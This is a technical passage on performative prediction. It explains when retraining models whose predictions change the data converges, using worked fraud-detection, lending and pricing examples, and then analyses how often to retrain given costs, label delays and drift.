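If εβ/γ is less than 1, retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a single model that further retraining leaves unchanged. These steps follow Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's shorter version of the proof, which drops the original theorem's condition that the gradient change smoothly with the parameters.

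In the coin example, squared error makes β and γ both equal to 2, so each round should cut the distance to the stable model to a fifth of its previous value. The actual distances, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, match this. At that rate, three rounds remove 99 percent of the initial distance. If εβ/γ were 0.9, the same reduction could take 44 rounds, which is more than three and a half years of monthly retraining.

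The theorem assumes that the operator knows each distribution exactly. For an operator with limited data, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining gets close to the stable model with high probability if ε is less than γ/(2β), half the previous limit, and each round uses enough cases. For general data with ten features and an outcome, their upper bound on the number of cases needed grows about 2,000-fold when the target distance from the stable model is halved. Methods that update the model slightly after each case have much better guarantees.

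### When the conditions fail

On the country road from the first section, each extra minute in the forecast shortened the drive by 1.5 minutes, so ε is 1.5. With squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition fails, which is why the forecasts swung ever wider. Suppose instead that fewer drivers follow the forecast and the drive takes 42 − 0.5p minutes. The stable forecast is still 28, but ε is now 0.5, so retraining approaches it, with forecasts going from 20 to 32, 26, 29 and 27.5.

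The conditions that guarantee a stable model exists are weaker than those that guarantee retraining converges. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model exists for any finite ε if the loss is continuous and convex and the parameters lie within a closed, bounded range. They also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the convergence theorem's conditions is missing.

Strong convexity is the least obvious of these requirements. In their example, the loss is βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equals εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so it is not strongly convex. If the current θ is positive, so is y, and retraining picks θ = −1. The outcome then becomes negative, and retraining picks θ = 1. Retraining alternates between these two values forever, however small ε is, unless it starts at the stable point, θ = 0.

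Regularisation, a common technique that penalises large parameters, can solve this problem. With a penalty of γθ²/2, retraining replaces θ with −(εβ/γ)θ. If β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.5, a θ that starts at 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125, and so on towards zero. The penalty also changes what the operator is optimising, so a very large one would make retraining stable but the model less accurate.

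Retraining can also fail because no stable model exists. Perdomo and colleagues consider a model that makes a single prediction θ between 0 and 1, with squared error as the loss. The outcome is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. An operator who predicts 0 observes an outcome of 1 and retrains to predict 1. The outcome is then 0, so the next model predicts 0, and the predictions alternate forever. The lowest possible squared error is 1/4, reached by predicting one half, where the outcome is 0.

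In this example the data jump when the prediction crosses one half, so no finite ε can describe the response. Because any action triggered by a threshold creates such a jump, Farina and Perdomo call the theorem's restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". They have developed methods that don't need these restrictions by mixing several models at random.

Strong convexity is also unrealistic for many modern models, because the loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters. Defining ε by parameters is awkward too, since people usually see only a model's decisions, and two networks with very different parameters can make the same decisions. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version of the theorem that measures both sensitivity and convexity by the model's predictions. Neural networks can meet this version's conditions more easily.

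### How far a stable model can be from the best one

If retraining does converge, the operator still needs to know how good the result is. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model θ_PS and every optimal model θ_PO satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

where L limits how much the loss can change when a case changes by a given distance. The bound holds if the loss is γ-strongly convex and the distribution map is ε-sensitive.

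Let d be the distance between the two models. The stable model has the lowest loss on its own data, and by strong convexity the optimal model's loss on that data is higher by at least γd²/2. Switching from that data to the data the optimal model produces lowers the optimal model's loss by at most Lεd. The optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

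For the coin, L is 1 if predictions must lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is 2 × 1 × 0.2/2 = 0.2. The actual distance is 0.083. If ε is small, the bound is also small, so an operator who simply keeps retraining will end up near the optimum.

With stronger feedback, the bound can become useless even though retraining still converges. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case where the only stable model has the highest performative risk of all. In a concrete version of their example, a hypothetical shop chooses how heavily to promote a product, from θ = 0 to θ = 1, and customers' interest z is 0.75θ. The shop's profit is θz − θ²/2, and its loss is the negative of that.

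At full promotion, interest is 0.75 and profit is 0.25. The shop's analysts treat this level of interest as given and calculate that cutting promotion to 0.75 would raise profit. When the shop makes the cut, interest drops to 0.56 and profit to 0.14. Retraining leads to further cuts until the shop promotes nothing and earns nothing. Each cut leaves the shop worse off, even though it is the best response to the latest data.

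In this example β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.75, so the convergence theorem applies. The bound on the distance is 1.5, which is no use to the shop because levels of promotion are never more than 1 apart.

Miller and colleagues found that the performative risk is bowl-shaped if ε is below γ/(2β), half the limit for convergence, and if a blend of two models produces data at least as favourable, on average, as a mixture of the two models' data. An operator can then find the optimum by trying small changes and keeping those that help. Above γ/(2β), the performative risk may not be bowl-shaped, and in the shop's case it is an upside-down bowl. Retraining may therefore converge smoothly to a bad model when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

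### A simulated lender

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation based on a public credit-scoring dataset. They used 18,357 past cases, each with ten features such as age and monthly income. Of these cases, 45 percent had ended in default. Applicants could manipulate three features: how much of their available credit they used, and how many open credit lines and property loans they had. The lender predicted defaults with logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features, and the researchers penalized large weights to make the loss strongly convex.

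The simulated applicants wanted a low score, but changing a feature carried a penalty that grew with the square of the change. Their best response was to shift each manipulable feature by ε times its weight, in the direction that lowered the score. A larger ε means a smaller penalty for the same change. Changing the features did not affect whether an applicant defaulted.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. A two-feature version made it possible to plot the performative risk as a surface and trace the successive models across it. Retraining stopped close to the optimum when ε was small and swung back and forth when it was large.

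The penalty made γ about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 met this condition. At that value, a weight of 1 leads applicants to shift a feature by just a hundredth of its standard deviation. Retraining also converged at values above the limit, so exceeding it doesn't mean that retraining will fail.

The credit records were real, but the researchers modelled the applicants' response with a formula instead of observing it. The simulation shows how retraining behaves if people respond this way, but it is not evidence of how strongly real borrowers respond. The simulated lender also had access to every applicant's outcome, including those of people a real lender might have rejected.

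This is typical of the field. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. To collect one, an operator would have to deploy many models and wait each time for people to adapt, which could be slow, expensive or unethical. The dataset would still cover only those models. The Kenyan experiment described earlier measured the response to particular scoring formulas, a small part of such a map.

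### The best commitment against offenders

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. A case drawn from D(θ) is a case as it would have been without the model, except that the person's best response to θ replaces its features. Its true outcome is unchanged. The performative risk is the operator's loss after everyone has responded. The Stackelberg solution minimises this loss, so it is the performative optimum, as Perdomo and colleagues point out.

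The card issuer's choice of threshold illustrates this. Suppose that a missed fraud costs the issuer £200 and a wrongly blocked payment costs it £20. Using the earlier figures for what happens after offenders adapt, its monthly losses are:

| Threshold | Frauds missed | Honest payments blocked | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,700 | 1,500 | £370,000 |
| 30 | 1,100 | 6,000 | £340,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 40,000 | £900,000 |

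Of these three thresholds, 30 is the best one to commit to, but an issuer that used it and then retrained would not keep it. Offenders lower their scores only as far as they need to, so at least 600 disguised frauds would score just below 30. Based on its records, the issuer would expect moving the threshold to 29 to stop all of them, saving at least £120,000.

Once the issuer does so, most of those offenders lower their scores by another point. If payments are spread evenly between the thresholds in the table, the change stops only about 30 more frauds, worth £6,000, while blocking about 1,700 more honest payments, at a cost of £34,000. To stay at the better threshold, the issuer has to reject a change that its latest data seem to support.

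The convergence theorem doesn't cover this example, because a loss that counts whole payments jumps each time the threshold passes one. When the theorem does apply, Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining leads to a classifier whose performative risk is close to that of the best classifier one could commit to in advance, if people respond only weakly. This was the first guarantee that retraining could work despite strategic behaviour.

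The calculated optimum is only as good as the assumption about how people respond to the rule. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) argues that the standard model, in which everyone responds perfectly, is a poor basis for choosing a rule. The model implies sudden jumps in the behaviour of the whole population that researchers often don't observe. Within a broad class of models of behaviour, assuming perfect responses also produces the optimal rule that imposes the highest social burden.

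Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that stable points can also disappear under the standard model as soon as some fraction of people, such as honest card customers, don't act strategically. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* instead proposes a model in which people respond with some random error. This is closer to the imprecise responses in the Kenyan experiment and leads to less extreme rules.

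## Retraining when the feedback is strong or keeps changing

The convergence theorem of 2020 requires the ratio εβ/γ, which later papers write as ρ, to be below 1. Just under that limit, retraining still converges, but when ρ is 0.99, removing 99 percent of the initial distance from the stable model can take 459 rounds. When ρ is 1 or more, the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, and a card issuer can't assume that its own ρ is below 1. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), the same ratio determines whether an operator can put valid error margins on its predictions.

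### A fraud forecast that defeats itself

Hardt studies strong feedback with a model in which the average outcome is

αf* + βf

Here f is the deployed model's prediction and β is the strength of the feedback, a different quantity from the β in the convergence theorem. The first term, αf*, is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, which Hardt calls the stable signal. The operator retrains with squared error plus a penalty of δf², which discourages large predictions. Each round then replaces f with

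(αf* + βf) / (1 + δ)

This multiplies the distance from the fixed point by |β|/(1 + δ). Unless retraining starts at the fixed point, it therefore converges if and only if |β| is less than 1 + δ.

Suppose a card issuer forecasts each month what share of a high-risk group of payments will be fraudulent. The higher the forecast, the more closely it checks the group, and closer checks drive offenders elsewhere. If the forecast is zero, it checks nothing and 60 percent of the payments are fraudulent, so αf* is 0.6. The issuer learns whether each payment was fraudulent and retrains monthly, starting from a forecast of zero.

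| Forecast after | β = −0.5 | β = −1.2 | β = −1.2, penalty δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 rounds | 0.30 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 rounds | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 4 rounds | 0.38 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Many rounds | 0.40 | 0 or 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Actual fraud rate after many rounds | 0.40 | 0.60 or 0 | 0.33 |

With β at −0.5, the forecasts overshoot but settle at 0.4, matching the actual fraud rate. With β at −1.2, a forecast of 0.6 drives away all the fraud. (The formula gives −0.12, but a fraud rate can't be negative.) The issuer then forecasts zero and relaxes its checks, and the fraud comes back. Every forecast fits the latest data perfectly but is wrong by 60 percentage points.

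If the issuer forecasts 0.273 in this case, the actual rate is also 0.273, so the forecast is performatively stable. But retraining would keep the forecast there only if it were exact, because any small error would grow by 20 percent each round and the forecasts would swing away again.

The penalty stops the swings but leaves the model miscalibrated, with the forecast settling at 0.22 while the actual rate is 0.33. At the penalised fixed point, the actual rate is always 1 + δ times the forecast. The issuer can't correct this by multiplying its forecast by 1.5 and acting on the result, because a forecast of 0.33 would lead to closer checks and cut the fraud rate to 0.2.

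A heavier penalty makes retraining settle faster but widens the gap between the forecast and the actual rate. When δ is 2, the forecast settles at 0.14 and the actual rate at 0.43. The checks are then so light that much of the fraud returns. This is a mild example of a wider problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* warns that extra regularisation can eliminate the equilibria an operator cares about.

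### When the ranking matters more than the number

Hardt's result is more encouraging for self-fulfilling predictions. If clicks on a video depend 90 percent on how prominently a platform displays it and 10 percent on its quality (β = 0.9, α = 0.1), the retrained model still ends up predicting quality. A video of quality 1 that starts with a prediction of 5 gets 4.6 in the next round and about 1.04 after 44 rounds.

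If β is 1.5, predictions without a penalty grow without limit. With δ at 1, they settle at a fifth of the true quality, so they understate quality but rank the videos correctly. The unpenalised loss does have formally stable predictions, but they equal −0.2 times the quality and therefore rank the best video last. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of alternatives but not their absolute values. An operator that needs only a ranking can also rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. He proved that this recovers the right ranking however strong the positive feedback is, but the proof doesn't cover self-defeating predictions.

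The ranking can change if some people respond more strongly than others. Suppose the issuer watches a second group of payments, in which 40 percent are fraudulent whatever it forecasts. With δ at 0.5, its forecast for this group settles at 0.27, above the 0.22 for the first group. This order matches the fraud that now takes place, 40 percent in the second group and 33 percent in the first, but it reverses the order of the fraud that would take place without checks. An issuer that used the ranking to decide where it could safely stop checking would choose the first group, which needs the checks more.

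### Finding the feedback from two retraining steps

An operator that knew β could calculate the correct forecast instead of waiting for retraining to find it. Hardt shows that two retraining steps are enough to calculate β, because each change in the prediction is β/(1 + δ) times the one before. In the last column of the table, the forecast rises from 0 to 0.4 and then falls by 0.32. The ratio of the two changes is −0.8, and multiplying it by 1 + δ, which is 1.5, gives a β of −1.2. The same forecasts give an αf* of 0.6, so the correct forecast is 0.6/2.2, or 0.273. The issuer can switch to that forecast after two rounds but must then keep it fixed, because ordinary retraining would move it away from the correct value.

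The method relies on the formula holding over the whole range of predictions. In the column without a penalty, the forecast rises by 0.6 and then falls by 0.6, which suggests a β of −1 and a correct forecast of 0.3. If the issuer adopted that forecast, the actual rate would be 0.24. The estimate is wrong because fraud can't fall below zero, which hides part of the offenders' response.

Outside drift does more damage. Suppose β is −0.5, there is no penalty, and the fraud rate without checks rises from 60 to 70 percent between the first round and the second. The forecasts are then 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and the estimated β is −0.33. If the rate had risen to 90 percent, the forecast would have stayed at 0.6 and the issuer would have concluded that its forecasts had no effect. Hardt's equations show that the operator can no longer isolate β from successive changes once the stable signal or the feedback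 varies over time, unless it knows something about how they vary.

Random error also limits the method. Once the forecasts have nearly settled, successive forecasts differ so little that random error can easily hide the differences. The best time to estimate β is therefore just after a large change of model, although offenders may still be adjusting then.

### Stability through a mixture of models

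An operator can reach a different kind of stability without knowing β or limiting the feedback. Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that a broad class of online learning algorithms, called "no-regret" algorithms, achieves it however the data respond. Online learning algorithms update a model each time new data arrive. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss that the best single model, chosen in hindsight, would have had on the same data. A no-regret algorithm drives the average regret per round towards zero, even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is convex.

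The proof uses the fact that the algorithm's guarantee holds even against an opponent free to choose any data, so it holds however people respond to a model. After T rounds, then, no fixed model would have done much better on the data the algorithm received. Suppose the operator keeps all T models and picks one at random for each prediction. On average, this mixture produces the same kind of data as the T rounds did. So no fixed model can beat the mixture on the mixture's own data by more than the average regret, and the operator has little reason to replace it.

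The guarantee applies to the mixture, not to any single model in it. In the earlier case, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so ordinary retraining alternates forever. If the operator instead trains on all the outcomes so far, the predictions go 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on. From the third prediction on, every other one is exactly one half and produces a 0, while the rest rise towards one half and produce a 1. The outcomes average one half, so no fixed prediction does noticeably better than the mixture on the combined data. But a prediction of one half is not stable on its own, because it produces only zeros.

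In this example, the mixture also comes close to the lowest possible loss. Stability doesn't guarantee this in general, as the shop that ended up promoting nothing shows.

A mixture also suits some uses better than others. Farina and Perdomo describe a school system that draws a model at random for each student, who then responds to that model's prediction. Offenders who test a fraud detector over many payments respond instead to its overall behaviour. To them the mixture is effectively a new detector, so the data it produces may not resemble the average of the data from the separate models. Customers might also object, because two identical payments could get different decisions by chance.

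In each round of this method, the operator must deploy a new model. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many deployments. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo give a faster method, in which each halving of the error adds a fixed number of deployments, roughly proportional to the number of model parameters. This is practical for a detector with a dozen parameters but not for a neural network with millions. They also prove that when the operator wants high accuracy, no method can do much better in the worst case.

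The same paper shows that if ρ is at most 1 and the loss is strongly convex and smooth, averaging the parameters of all the models in such a mixture gives a single stable model. This works even when ρ is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining may fail.

### Why a single stable model may be out of reach

Above that limit, an operator who insists on a single model may find that no stable one exists, as in the example with the jump at one half. Even if one exists, finding it may take too long.

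*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that the search is PPAD-complete when ρ exceeds 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with many possible moves. Finding a very precise answer is hard even when ρ is only slightly above 1, while finding a rough one becomes hard at somewhat higher values. The paper also proves that any retraining method, whatever its schedule, needs an exponential number of rounds in the worst case.

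These results hold even for a squared-error loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters. They are compatible with Hardt's two-step method because the hard cases limit the parameters to a range. Without limits, a stable model in a linear setting is the solution of a set of linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. With limits, the search must also find which parameters end up at the edge of the range. That is easy with one forecast, but with hundreds of interacting parameters the number of combinations becomes enormous. The results also describe the worst case, so a typical detector may not be hard to stabilise.

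### Responses that build up over time

In the basic theory, people's responses depend only on the current model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. In one of their examples, groups of loan applicants learn about a new model at different speeds, so the slowest may still be reacting to a model the bank has already replaced. In another, a fixed share of the population adjusts to the current model in each round.

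This kind of memory can make retraining fail even when it meets the basic theory's condition for convergence. In a third example, each outcome equals 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the prediction. The model has learned to predict the previous outcome, so the two effects add up, and each round replaces the prediction θ with 1 + 2εθ. If ε is 0.6, the predictions go from 1 to 2.2, 3.6 and 5.4 and grow without limit. Without the memory, each round would give 1 + 0.6θ, and the predictions would settle at 2.5. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where β and γ are the constants of the 2020 theorem. In this example, that condition lowers the limit on ε from 1 to 0.5.

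A gradual response can also help. To apply their model of it to the self-defeating fraud forecast, let β be −1.2 and suppose that only half of the offenders adjust each month. After a forecast of 0.6, the fraud rate falls to 0.3 instead of zero. The next forecasts are 0.3, 0.27 and 0.273, so retraining finds the correct forecast within a few months. If the issuer waited for everyone to adjust before retraining, the forecast would again swing between 0.6 and zero.

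Brown and colleagues compared immediate with delayed retraining in a simulation. They gave three groups the same credit records from the previous section's lender simulation, and each group responded one round later than the one before. Retraining every round reached the stable model sooner, but retraining every third round, after all the groups had caught up, took fewer retrainings unless the response was very strong. The best-informed group, which responded first, gained under both schedules. At a moderate strength of response, it received about 2 percent more favourable predictions over the first ten rounds than the worst-informed group.

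### Drift that is only partly performative

Fraud also changes for reasons unrelated to the detector. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) treat each round's data as a mixture: a share w comes from an outside source that may change over time, and the remaining 1 − w responds to the model. The stable model then changes from round to round, and retraining has to keep up with it.

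Outside data make it easier for retraining to approach the stable model, because each round multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − w)ρ. If ρ is 1.5, the basic theory offers no guarantee, but when 40 percent of the data come from outside, the factor is 0.9, so each round still brings the model closer. However, the stable model may have moved by the time the new model is in use. Lee and Zrnic bound the total extra loss from retraining, compared with using the current stable model in every round, by a constant times the initial distance plus the total distance that the stable model travels. Retraining therefore works well when outside conditions change slowly, but the bound becomes useless when they undergo large, frequent changes.

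Even regular seasonal changes can cause trouble. Suppose β is −0.5 and the fraud rate without checks alternates between 60 percent in a quiet season and 80 percent in a busy one. An issuer that retrains once a season ends up forecasting 67 percent in the quiet season, when the actual rate is 27 percent, and 27 percent in the busy season, when the actual rate is 67 percent. A constant forecast of 47 percent would be wrong by only 10 points each time. Hardt proved that retraining under a repeating pattern like this one settles into the same cycle wherever it starts, but the forecasts in that cycle may be poor.

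Lee and Zrnic tested the two effects on data about 30,000 credit card customers, again with a formula for how people respond. When the outside population changed at random in every round, the outside data disturbed retraining, which did better if their share shrank quickly. When the outside population stayed the same, the outside data steadied retraining, which did better if their share remained large.

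They also analyse a method for finding the best model, not just a stable one. The operator uses slightly different models on two halves of the population, compares their losses and moves towards the better one. Both halves experience the same outside drift, so the comparison removes its effect. An issuer could estimate β in the same way. If it forecasts fraud rates of 0.3 for one random half and 0.5 for the other, and the actual rates are 0.45 and 0.35, then β is −0.5 whatever the season. The estimate will exaggerate the feedback if offenders move from the closely checked half to the other.

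### How well the theory fits fraud

Most of these results assume that the operator sees every outcome. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining can go badly wrong when it uses only the accepted cases. In their example, every loan applicant would repay, but nine in ten have a feature that the lender's simple model counts against them. If the lender saw all the outcomes, the model would learn to ignore the feature. A lender that accepts only the other tenth sees them all repay and concludes that the feature is as informative as the model allows. It keeps rejecting the nine in ten, although nobody in the example has responded to the model.

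Their remedy is to estimate a range for the chance that each rejected applicant would have repaid, and to train against the worst case within it. In each round, the resulting model is closer to one trained on complete data when fewer applicants are rejected and the range is narrower. In their lending simulation, this came close to the results of retraining with every applicant's outcome. A card issuer could narrow the range for blocked payments by releasing some of them at random.

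A deeper objection is that offenders invent new methods and remember them. An issuer that brought back last year's detector would therefore not get last year's fraud, as it would if the same model always produced the same data. For example, the criminals who trick British bank customers into revealing one-time passcodes would still know how to do this if a bank changed its fraud model.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner defend the assumption as a deliberate simplification that isolates model deployment as one cause of drift. Offenders also reuse old methods, as the simulated spammer of 2004 did with camouflage words, and a fixed distribution map describes this behaviour well. Brown and colleagues concede that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed response rule exists. They interpret their guarantees as saying that retraining is sensible if people's responses are not too sensitive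 to the model or to history.

The extensions answer only part of the objection. Brown and colleagues' model uses the previous data to represent everything people remember. But offenders who know a trick and haven't used it yet leave the same data as offenders who don't know it, though they will respond differently to the next detector. Lee and Zrnic's outside source can represent a new scam that spreads from another country, but not one that offenders devise in response to the detector, because the source doesn't depend on the detector.

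The online learning result does cover offenders who invent new methods, because Farina and Perdomo extended it to data that depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. It guarantees that the sequence of models does about as well, on average, as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. Against inventive offenders, that may be a low standard. If they switched to a new method every month, and any one detector could catch only one method, the best fixed detector would catch about a twelfth of a year's fraud, and an algorithm could miss the other eleven-twelfths and still meet the guarantee.

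How much this matters depends on how often offenders find new methods. Suppose β is −0.5 and the issuer's forecast has settled at 0.4 when a new method raises the fraud rate without checks from 60 to 80 percent. The next three forecasts are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, close to the new stable value of 0.53. If new methods appear once a year, a forecast retrained monthly is near a stable point most of the time, and the theory describes the periods between new methods fairly well. If they appear every month, the forecasts never settle, and the issuer gains more from spotting new methods early than from a guarantee that the forecasts will converge.

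## How often to retrain

The theorems in the last two sections cover the number of retraining rounds but not the cost of each one. An operator pays for computing, engineers and testing, and each new model may behave unexpectedly. If the operator waits too long to retrain, the old model misses more fraud. The best interval depends on how the cost and risk of retraining compare with the losses from that fraud, how soon labels arrive and how quickly offenders respond.

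### A simple schedule

Suppose, as an illustration, that a card issuer's weekly losses grow by d for every week since it last retrained its detector, and that each retraining costs c. If the issuer retrains every T weeks, the extra loss climbs from zero to dT and averages dT/2 a week. Retraining costs c/T a week. The total is

dT/2 + c/T

This is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/d)

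With c = £16,000 and d = £2,000, the best interval is four weeks.

| Interval | Extra losses per week | Retraining cost per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | £1,000 | £16,000 | £17,000 |
| 2 weeks | £2,000 | £8,000 | £10,000 |
| 4 weeks | £4,000 | £4,000 | £8,000 |
| 8 weeks | £8,000 | £2,000 | £10,000 |
| 16 weeks | £16,000 | £1,000 | £17,000 |

Retraining at twice or half the best interval costs only a quarter more, so the issuer can work with rough estimates of c and d. Larger firms should retrain more often. A processor with a hundred times as many payments and the same retraining cost would lose an extra £200,000 for each week of the model's age, and its best interval would be about three days.

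### Late labels

If a label takes eight weeks to arrive, a model that the issuer trains today has learned only from fraud at least eight weeks old. Its extra losses therefore start at 8 × £2,000 = £16,000 a week instead of zero. The best retraining interval is still four weeks, but the total rises from £8,000 to £24,000 a week. The issuer would still lose £16,000 a week even if retraining were free and continuous.

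Faster labels may therefore be worth more than faster retraining. Cutting the label delay from eight weeks to four would save £8,000 a week, as much as making retraining free. Halving the cost of retraining would save only about £2,300 a week. ACI Worldwide, which sells fraud detection, says that without timely checks it takes days or weeks to learn whether most transactions were fraudulent. An issuer could shorten the delay by paying investigators to check a sample of recent payments.

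A payment company could also train its model on recent payments before all the disputes are in, but then it would count undisputed frauds as honest payments. If cardholders dispute 30 percent of frauds within two weeks, 70 percent of the frauds in two-week-old data are wrongly labeled honest. Stripe avoided this by leaving the latest two months out of the training data for the model that Manapat described.

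The delay also means that retraining takes longer to reach a stable model. If labels arrive eight weeks late and retraining happens every four weeks, the newest labels come from payments screened by a model that went live 12 weeks earlier, so each correction responds to that older model's effects. Retraining every week would shorten the lag only to nine weeks.

### When offenders finish adapting

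Losses cannot rise linearly forever. Suppose that offenders adapt fully to each new detector within s weeks and then cause a constant extra loss of M a week. Ignoring label delay, retraining cuts the extra loss from M to zero, after which it rises linearly back to M over s weeks. Retraining therefore saves an average of M/2 a week over that period, or Ms/2 in total, so it is worthwhile only if its cost, c, is below that total.

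When retraining saves money, the best interval is √(2cs/M), which is shorter than s. Intervals longer than s still cost less than never retraining, but the issuer spends part of each cycle facing offenders who have fully adapted. The table uses a retraining cost of £16,000 and a maximum extra loss of £16,000 a week.

| Time offenders take to adapt | Most that one retraining can save | Best interval | Weekly cost |
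|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | £64,000 | 4 weeks | £8,000 |
| 4 weeks | £32,000 | 2.8 weeks | £11,300 |
| 2 weeks | £16,000 | Retraining only breaks even | £16,000 |
| 1 week | £8,000 | Never retrain | £16,000 |

As offenders adapt faster, the issuer should retrain more often, up to the point where retraining is no longer worth the money. Beyond that point, it would do better to stop retraining and spend the money on reducing M, for example with signals that are hard to fake.

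Retraining on a fixed schedule suits a gradual decline in performance. After a sudden decline, retraining once may be enough if the cause is an outside change, such as a new payment app, but it helps only briefly if offenders have found a way around the detector.

Suppose one outside change a year adds £16,000 a week to losses until the issuer retrains. The best fixed schedule, retraining about every ten weeks, would cost roughly £163,000 a year in retraining and extra losses. If the issuer instead noticed the change within a week and retrained only then, the total would be £32,000. Even with eight false alarms a year, this would cost less than the fixed schedule. Late labels would add about the same amount to both totals.

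### Forecasting a model's decline

An issuer rarely knows d in advance, and real models don't decline in a straight line. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, instead forecast future performance from the records of past models. They choose the retraining schedule that minimises

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period)

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of misclassifying every case in one period. If α is 0.1, a retraining costs as much as misclassifying 10 percent of a period's cases.

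They proved that the best schedule over T periods includes at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is the most that training on data one period newer can change the error rate. With eight periods, an α of 0.5 and an L of 1 percentage point, the limit is 0.93, so the best schedule includes no retraining.

Their method makes a decision in each period:

1. It measures how past models performed on data from their own period and from later ones.
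2. It fits a simple regression that predicts a model's error from when the operator trained it, when the operator uses it, the gap between the two and how far the data have shifted.
3. It uses the regression to estimate a range of possible future costs for retraining now and for keeping the current model.
4. It retrains if the 95th percentile of cost is lower with retraining, which guards against forecasts that are too optimistic.

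The regression has to be simple because operators usually have records of at most 10 to 20 past models. Regol and colleagues compared their method with CARA, an earlier method that also accounts for retraining costs, and with several drift alarms, including ADWIN. The table gives average results for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. A lower total cost is better.

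| | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regol and colleagues' method | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| ADWIN alarm | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The new method performed almost as well as perfect foresight when retraining was expensive. When retraining was cheap, it still outperformed the alternatives but retrained less than half as often as it should have. The alarm did not depend on cost, so it triggered retraining equally often in both cases.

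Across a range of retraining costs, the new method did best on six of seven datasets, and CARA did slightly better on the seventh, which covered flight delays. On the dataset closest to fraud, a set of genuine and fake Yelp reviews, the new method's average cost was 0.1293, compared with 0.1294 for CARA and 0.1275 for perfect foresight. Better timing could have reduced this cost only slightly.

*When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* was written partly by researchers who work on risk models at the payment service Cash App. It describes such models as especially prone to ageing because the people they screen are adversarial. But its method doesn't model feedback, because it assumes that the same data will arrive whether or not the operator retrains.

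That assumption could mislead a fraud team. The method estimates how models age partly by testing old ones on later data. Once an issuer has replaced a detector, offenders stop trying to evade it and adapt to its successor. The old detector may then do better on recent fraud than it would have if the issuer had kept using it. A forecast based on such tests would underestimate how quickly a detector gets worse while in use, and the issuer would retrain too rarely.

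### Retraining after an alarm

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of fixed schedules with alarms, based on 400 experiments on 23,190 samples of Android malware dated from 2005 to 2020. The researchers sorted each of five malware families by date and divided it into batches of 50 samples. Each model had to tell two families apart.

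They compared never retraining a model, training a new one for every batch, and retraining only when one of three alarms detected drift. The alarms checked for changes in the samples' features and needed no labels. These are the average results for the neural network, the most accurate of the four model types under regular retraining.

| Retraining | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | All |
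| Every batch | 96.7% | None |
| Alarm based on outliers | 94.9% | About 65% |
| Alarm based on clusters | 94.8% | About 58% |
| Alarm based on a statistical test | 93.8% | About 69% |

Compared with retraining on every batch, using the outlier alarm to decide when to retrain lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points and avoided about 65 percent of the retrainings. The alarm is therefore the cheapest option when one retraining costs more than misclassifying about 3 percent of a batch but less than misclassifying about 35 percent. Retraining on every batch is cheaper below that range, and never retraining is cheaper above it.

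These accuracy figures are probably too high for a working system. Berruz Chungata and colleagues trained each new model on 30 samples from a batch and tested it on the other 20, which assumes that labels arrive without delay. They also tuned the models on the test samples, which they say gives an upper bound on performance. They did this for all three approaches, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute figures. The experiments show that retraining helps a model keep up with recorded changes, but the malware was already on file, so they could not test how its writers would respond to the retrained models.

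### Releasing every update or waiting

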